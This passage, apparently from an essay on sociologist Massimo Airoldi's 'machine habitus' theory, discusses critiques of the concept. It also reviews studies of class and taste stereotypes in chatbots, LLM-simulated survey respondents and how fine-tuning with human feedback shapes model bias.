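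Airoldi accepts much of this in the book, where he says he wants to "restate the obvious in a sociologically less obvious fashion". He gave Rannisto and Tikka a stronger answer, saying that scholars of technology have mostly analysed local practices and particular relations between people and machines, and have seldom asked what these add up to in a whole society. He wants to ask sociology's classic questions, about how societies reproduce themselves and change, in a world full of machine learning. This fairly describes what the four scenarios add, but the book offers them as a framework for such research, and the large-scale evidence has yet to be gathered.

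Silva's main complaint about the theory is that Airoldi is vague about "entanglement". Some theorists use the word for things so bound up together that nobody can tell them apart, and Silva could not find out how this fits with the book's other terms. The objection is serious because cultural alignment compares a person's dispositions with a machine's outputs, so the two must be separate. Barbeta Viñas understands the entanglements as knots in which user and machine each bring their own history to the encounter. On that reading the comparison still works, but the word loses its stronger theoretical meaning.

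Silva also objects that Bourdieu's habitus resembles a "print" that hardly changes, and that Airoldi spends little time on such criticism. This is the familiar charge of determinism, and Airoldi told Rannisto and Tikka that the answer depends on which of Bourdieu's books one reads. People improvise in *Outline of a Theory of Practice*, while there seems to be no escape from class in *Distinction*. Airoldi thinks that the habitus makes some lives more probable than others without determining them, but he agrees that Bourdieu treated it as too firmly fixed in early life.

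To correct this, he turns to the French sociologist Bernard Lahire, who showed that dispositions can change over time because people go through many kinds of socialization, some of them contradictory. The teacher may have learned one taste from her parents and another from her friends at university. Airoldi applies the same idea to machines, which keep learning from new users and new data. He sees a risk that anyone who studies people and machines together can slip into technological as well as social determinism. He adds that algorithms make naive mistakes, and that people can resist algorithms because they have friends and families and do not face the machine alone.

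According to Barbeta Viñas, some of this is already in the book, so Silva's criticism is a little harsh. But Lahire's correction weakens the concept of habitus, which explains less about what people will do next the more easily their dispositions change and contradict one another.

A company can replace a recommender overnight, faster than any person could change, or leave a model unchanged for years. In either case the company decides, and neither Bourdieu nor Lahire had to deal with dispositions that somebody owns.

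### A habitus without a body

For Bourdieu, the habitus involves the body as well as the mind. Airoldi felt disgust in the restaurant in Milan before he had time to think, whereas a recommender can keep neomelodic music away from educated listeners without feeling anything. Airoldi described the machine habitus to Rannisto and Tikka as automatic "body language without a body", but this description doesn't explain how Bourdieu's concept can apply to something that has no body.

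Machines' lack of consciousness is less of a problem. Airoldi grants that they "have no consciousness or meaningful understanding of reality", but argues that they still help to reproduce society. This argument departs little from Bourdieu, since the human habitus also works without deliberate thought. Barbeta Viñas recalls that Bourdieu himself compared the habitus to a computer program in a 1990 interview.

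Machines' lack of interests is a harder problem for the theory. People in Bourdieu's fields compete for money and recognition, and their habitus gives them a sense of what is worth competing for. The streaming service's software gains nothing when the teacher likes a song, though the company does. In *Teorie e dimensioni del potere algoritmico*, Airoldi (2024) reports a shared view among researchers that machines can act in ways that do not mechanically reflect their developers' intentions. That may justify treating machines as agents of some sort, but it does not show that they have anything to win or lose.

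Another question is whose habitus the machine has. A person acquires a habitus from a particular place in society, and IAQOS more or less did too, but a recommender with millions of users learns from rich and poor listeners at once. Airoldi could reply that the local data context gives the recommender a position, since its suggestions to the teacher reflect her place in society. But that position is the teacher's, so the recommender would have as many positions as it has users.

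All this suggests that "machine habitus" is an analogy, which is mostly how Airoldi uses it. In 2023 he called it a useful heuristic for taking machine learning seriously in sociological research. A heuristic only has to draw attention to what researchers might otherwise miss, such as how an accurate prediction can keep two kinds of music apart. Anyone who takes the term literally also has to explain how a system can have a habitus when it has no social position and nothing at stake.

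## The return to Milan and the study of chatbots, 2021–2026

Airoldi returned to the University of Milan on 27 December 2021, the month *Machine Habitus* came out, as an assistant professor in the Department of Social and Political Sciences. The contract ran for three years, according to the CV published by the university. By November 2025 he was an associate professor, according to the university's *Airoldi Massimo* page.

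He has taught "Consumer Culture" to master's students in communication, and marketing to people training to run trade fairs and events. From 2022 to 2025 he sat on the board of the doctoral programme he had completed himself, and he has supervised two doctoral students, Luca Giuffrè and Laura Bruschi. He and Giuffrè wrote the chapter on "algorithm" for a 2024 book of sociological key words. With Ilir Rama and Alessandro Gandini, his co-author from the first YouTube studies, he wrote a similar chapter for a 2025 volume on media studies. He also continued his consumer research. In 2020 he and B. Rosenthal had presented a paper on people who promote guns in Brazil, and in 2024 they published an article on online "consumer counterpublics".

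### How listeners rank music

In *The nested relationality of perceived legitimacy*, Airoldi (2024) went back to the YouTube comments and the library survey from his thesis to ask whether Italian listeners share one ranking of good and bad music or each scene has its own.

Airoldi used a list of positive and negative words to sort 130,577 comments on 498 artists. He then looked for comments that mentioned an artist other than the one in the video. Under a video by the pop-rock band Negramaro, for example, somebody asked whether others had ever heard real music, and named Mina, Lucio Battisti, Fabrizio De André and Franco Battiato. Bourdieu had argued that people always judge a work against others they regard as typical, and such comments show which works those are. Airoldi drew a network with arrows from each video's artist to the other artists mentioned in the comments, and marked each mention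 as praise, an insult or neither.

Rap fans mostly compared rappers with other rappers. Italian rappers of the 1990s and Americans such as Tupac Shakur stood for authentic rap, and current stars like Fedez for selling out. Fans of Italian pop used different points of comparison. But a few names had the same meaning in almost every genre. Rap fans also praised De André, a singer-songwriter, and fans of several genres used Justin Bieber and the pop singer Gigi D'Alessio as insults. Airoldi calls this structure "nested" because each genre has its own ranking inside a broader one that most listeners recognise. He compares it to a mountain chain with many summits, rather than the ladder earlier researchers had imagined.

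The survey also recorded the social position of the people judging the music, which YouTube comments do not reveal. Respondents named artists who stood for "good" and "bad" music, and Airoldi divided the respondents into eight groups by education, age and gender. About 36 per cent of women born before 1980 who had degrees named a leading classical composer as good music, compared with 4 per cent of younger women without degrees. The groups agreed more about bad music, and D'Alessio and Fedez each got more than 60 mentions.

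Airoldi calls the comparison between groups exploratory, and some groups were very small. The published percentages imply that there were only 26 younger men without a degree. The evidence for the nested rankings is better, since it comes from thousands of comments and the survey answers largely agree with it. But it is evidence about reputations, because, as Airoldi notes, a commenter who holds up De André as a standard may not listen to him. The difference between what people say about music and what they like became important when Airoldi turned to machines that learn from text.

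### Interviewing chatbots

Researchers can ask a chatbot what sort of person listens to rap, which they cannot do with YouTube's recommender. In April 2023 Airoldi told Rannisto and Tikka that machines could now fill in questionnaires and give interviews, and that such strange research practices might become ordinary.

Rama and Airoldi (2025), in *The sociocultural roots of artificial conversations*, tried this out in 39 interviews with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion. They chose class as their subject because research on bias in AI had mostly dealt with gender and race. They first asked the chatbot to play a person with a particular kind of job. The six kinds included four specific jobs (hairdresser, construction worker, computer scientist and humanities professor) and two broader categories (blue-collar workers and highly skilled professionals).

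The chatbots gave these characters lifestyles and tastes that varied systematically with class. Rama and Airoldi see this pattern as a habitus visible in the models' outputs. They also found that the results depended partly on each product's design and underlying infrastructure, not only on the training data.

The choice of jobs suits Bourdieu's theory, which distinguishes cultural capital from money. A professor of literature usually has more cultural capital than money, while the reverse may be true of a computer scientist. But the jobs also differ by gender. Most construction workers are men and most hairdressers are women, so a difference between these two characters could come from gender associations in the model.

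The 39 interviews covered three chatbots and six kinds of job, an average of just over two interviews per combination, and chatbots vary their answers from one conversation to the next. A pattern across all 39 interviews is therefore much more trustworthy than, say, a contrast between Gemini's hairdresser and Replika's. There is also no standard procedure yet. In *A Sociological Eye on AI*, Solaroli and Garzonio reviewed social scientists' recent work on generative AI and found it fragmented and without a common paradigm.

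Playing a role may also not reveal a habitus. A novelist from a professor's family can write a convincing hairdresser without having a hairdresser's dispositions, and a chatbot can play both characters within a minute. The interviews show what the model associates with a job title. Airoldi could answer that these associations are the habitus, because the model draws on them without being asked for a stereotype. That is reasonable, but it changes the concept somewhat, since Bourdieu's habitus belongs to a person with a place in society and the model's associations cover everybody's place.

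### Half a million simulated listeners

Interviews with chatbots cannot by themselves show whether real hairdressers and professors have these tastes. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared simulated people with real ones, though in another country and with other models. For each of 9,249 respondents to a 2012 American survey on participation in the arts, they wrote a prompt giving the person's age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and urban or rural home, and stating that the year was 2012. They then asked the model whether this person liked each of 17 kinds of music.

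They repeated this 30 times per respondent with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and 15 times each with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, all released in 2025. This gave 554,940 simulated respondents, who liked far more genres than the real ones. The table gives the percentage of respondents who liked each of several genres, and the average share of all 17 genres that a respondent liked.

| | Real respondents | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
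|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk | 19 | 82 | 45 | 61 |
| Gospel | 26 | 86 | 76 | 89 |
| Classical | 28 | 56 | 47 | 54 |
| Hip-hop | 19 | 18 | 24 | 19 |
| Reggae | 16 | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| Average share of genres liked | 24 | 46 | 40 | 46 |

Ma and colleagues also examined which tastes go together, which matters most for a theory like Bourdieu's. For each of the 136 pairs of genres they calculated Cramér's V, which runs from 0, when liking one genre is unrelated to liking the other, to 1, when one answer fully predicts the other. The average was similar in the simulation (0.25) and the survey (0.26), but the values for individual pairs barely matched, with a correlation of only 0.06. Blues and classic rock, which often share listeners in reality (0.40), were almost unrelated in the simulation (0.04), while the value for hip-hop and bluegrass rose from 0.07 in the survey to 0.61 in the simulation.

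Cramér's V measures the strength of an association but not its direction, and the 0.61 more likely means that the simulated hip-hop fans avoided bluegrass than that they loved it. The models associated bluegrass with white respondents and hip-hop with non-white ones much more strongly than the survey did, and this alone would reduce the overlap between the two audiences.

The results on class are the most relevant to Airoldi. Income made no clear difference to whether real respondents liked classical music, jazz or opera, once Ma and colleagues had controlled for education, age and the other characteristics, but richer simulated respondents were more likely to enjoy all three. The simulated answers reflected a hierarchy of high and low culture that Ma and colleagues associate with the mid-twentieth century.

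However, income is only one part of class. Ma and colleagues held education constant and did not report how well the models reproduced its effect, though Bourdieu considered education a main source of cultural capital. Educated Americans may well like classical music more than others do, whatever they earn. In Airoldi's survey, ideas of good music varied with education. The American study therefore shows that the models exaggerate the link between taste and income, but not how far they exaggerate the link between taste and class in Bourdieu's full sense.

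### Stereotypes and the social order

Both studies found that chatbots associate tastes with social positions. They used different models and methods, one relying on a few long conversations and the other on hundreds of thousands of short answers, so the class stereotypes are unlikely to be an accident of one prompt.

But Airoldi's theory claims more than this. He told Rannisto and Tikka that what matters is how machines learn from the cultural traces of the social world and reproduce its structural order. The simulated Americans' tastes were connected in a pattern that was not found in the survey. A model that gets these connections so wrong has not absorbed the structure of taste in the way the theory suggests it should.

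Ma and colleagues suggest that the training text may be responsible. People write that opera is for the elite and hip-hop for the young, so a model can learn both statements. Hardly anybody writes down all the music they like alongside their income. This explanation fits Airoldi's work on YouTube rather well. The recommender learned from what people played next, whereas a language model learns largely from what they write, including comments about what counts as real music. His slogan "Society In, Society Out" works better for the recommender, because a model trained on text takes in a great deal of talk about society, much of it old or exaggerated.

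A false stereotype can still help maintain inequality if people act on it. Market research companies have begun to offer panels of simulated consumers. If a concert hall relied on such a panel, it might advertise opera only in rich neighbourhoods, and its audience would then become richer. This would be techno-social reproduction even though the model was wrong about who likes opera. Neither study followed what people did with the answers, so this remains hypothetical.

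### Is a chatbot like a spam filter?

When Rannisto and Tikka asked whether large language models changed anything for the theory, Airoldi said he did not think so. A simple spam filter and a large language model were "not very different" from this point of view, because the biases in both are only the visible part of a deeper culture. He thought systems like ChatGPT mainly made the culture in machines easier for researchers and the public to see.

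A spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as junk, and so picks up their idea of what a suspicious message looks like. After a chatbot's first round of learning, its makers also hire people to judge its answers, then adjust the model towards the answers these people prefer. Engineers call this fine-tuning with human feedback.

In *Autocompleting inequality*, Zajko (2025) adopts the concept of machine habitus but argues that fine-tuning reshapes what a model reproduces. The evidence comes mainly from documents published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, along with some experiments with chatbots and image generators. OpenAI gave 16 pages of instructions to the people who judged answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Even instructions this detailed leave much unsaid, and the workers learn to guess what the client wants.

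Fine-tuning can weaken a pattern. When testers asked an early version of GPT-4 who was getting married, it made up a couple called Lisa and Mark. The released version asked for more context instead of assuming a man and a woman. In other cases fine-tuning only hides the pattern. Zajko cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, in which models avoided open racism about African Americans but still judged speakers of African-American English more harshly.

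A company can also reverse its policy. OpenAI announced that its image generator DALL-E 3 would show more varied people, and used portraits of veterinarians as an example. When Zajko requested such a portrait 40 times in August 2024, almost all the veterinarians were white.

Airoldi's theory can account for all this. The company that sets the goals is the *deus in machina*, and the paid judges are trainers. So he is right that a chatbot, like a spam filter, gets its dispositions from people. But the machine may not repeat the order in its data, because the company decides which parts of that order to work against. The same is true of recommenders to some extent, as Amazon's list of banned keywords showed, but fine-tuning affects nearly everything a chatbot produces.

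Ma and colleagues also suspect that training models to be agreeable made the simulated respondents say yes to so much music. If so, fine-tuning added a pattern that was in neither the society nor the text. Testing this would require comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning, which they could not do.

Zajko also notes that developers have paid little attention to class. The form InstructGPT workers filled in covered ten protected categories, such as race, sex, age and disability, and companies' concerns about bias typically leave out economic class. This could explain why Rama and Airoldi found class stereotypes so readily. But neglect cannot explain everything, because Ma and colleagues found the worst distortions in the links between taste and race, and developers do care about race. Fine-tuning mostly targets insults and open discrimination. Giving every Black respondent a taste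 for jazz is not an insult, so the people judging a model's answers may see nothing to correct.

According to Zajko, the companies' main motive is commercial. What they call AI safety largely protects them from scandals like that of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to produce racist messages. Zajko complains that the "human values" with which the companies say they align AI are in practice those of the market. The documents are better evidence of what the companies told their workers to do than of why they did so. Still, a company that wants to avoid scandal has little reason to worry about what music a chatbot thinks a hairdresser owns.

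### Public statements on AI

Airoldi has discussed these concerns with audiences outside the university. In November 2022 he spoke at Milan's Book City festival on risks, prejudices and opacity in an automated society. In March 2025 he took part in a public meeting in Rivolta d'Adda, a small town in Lombardy, on whether AI was an opportunity or a danger. He has also written about the complexity and biases of AI for a corporate communication magazine.

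His fullest public statement about the future is in the interview with Rannisto and Tikka. He said that he was very bad at predicting, but that the AI industry was moving in some frightening directions. His example was the use of image generators in online advertising, which he already found dystopian. He was pessimistic mainly about the extraction of data for profit. The opacity of AI also worried him, partly as a researcher, because even computer scientists had had only limited success in making it explainable.

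He was reasonably optimistic that people and machines could work together more fairly and openly. He said that automated systems could serve creative work, science, local communities and sustainability if people imagined them differently, and that sociology might help people do so. Zajko agrees that developers could steer generative AI towards other values, but expects only limited change from organisations whose main interest is a product that is safe to sell.
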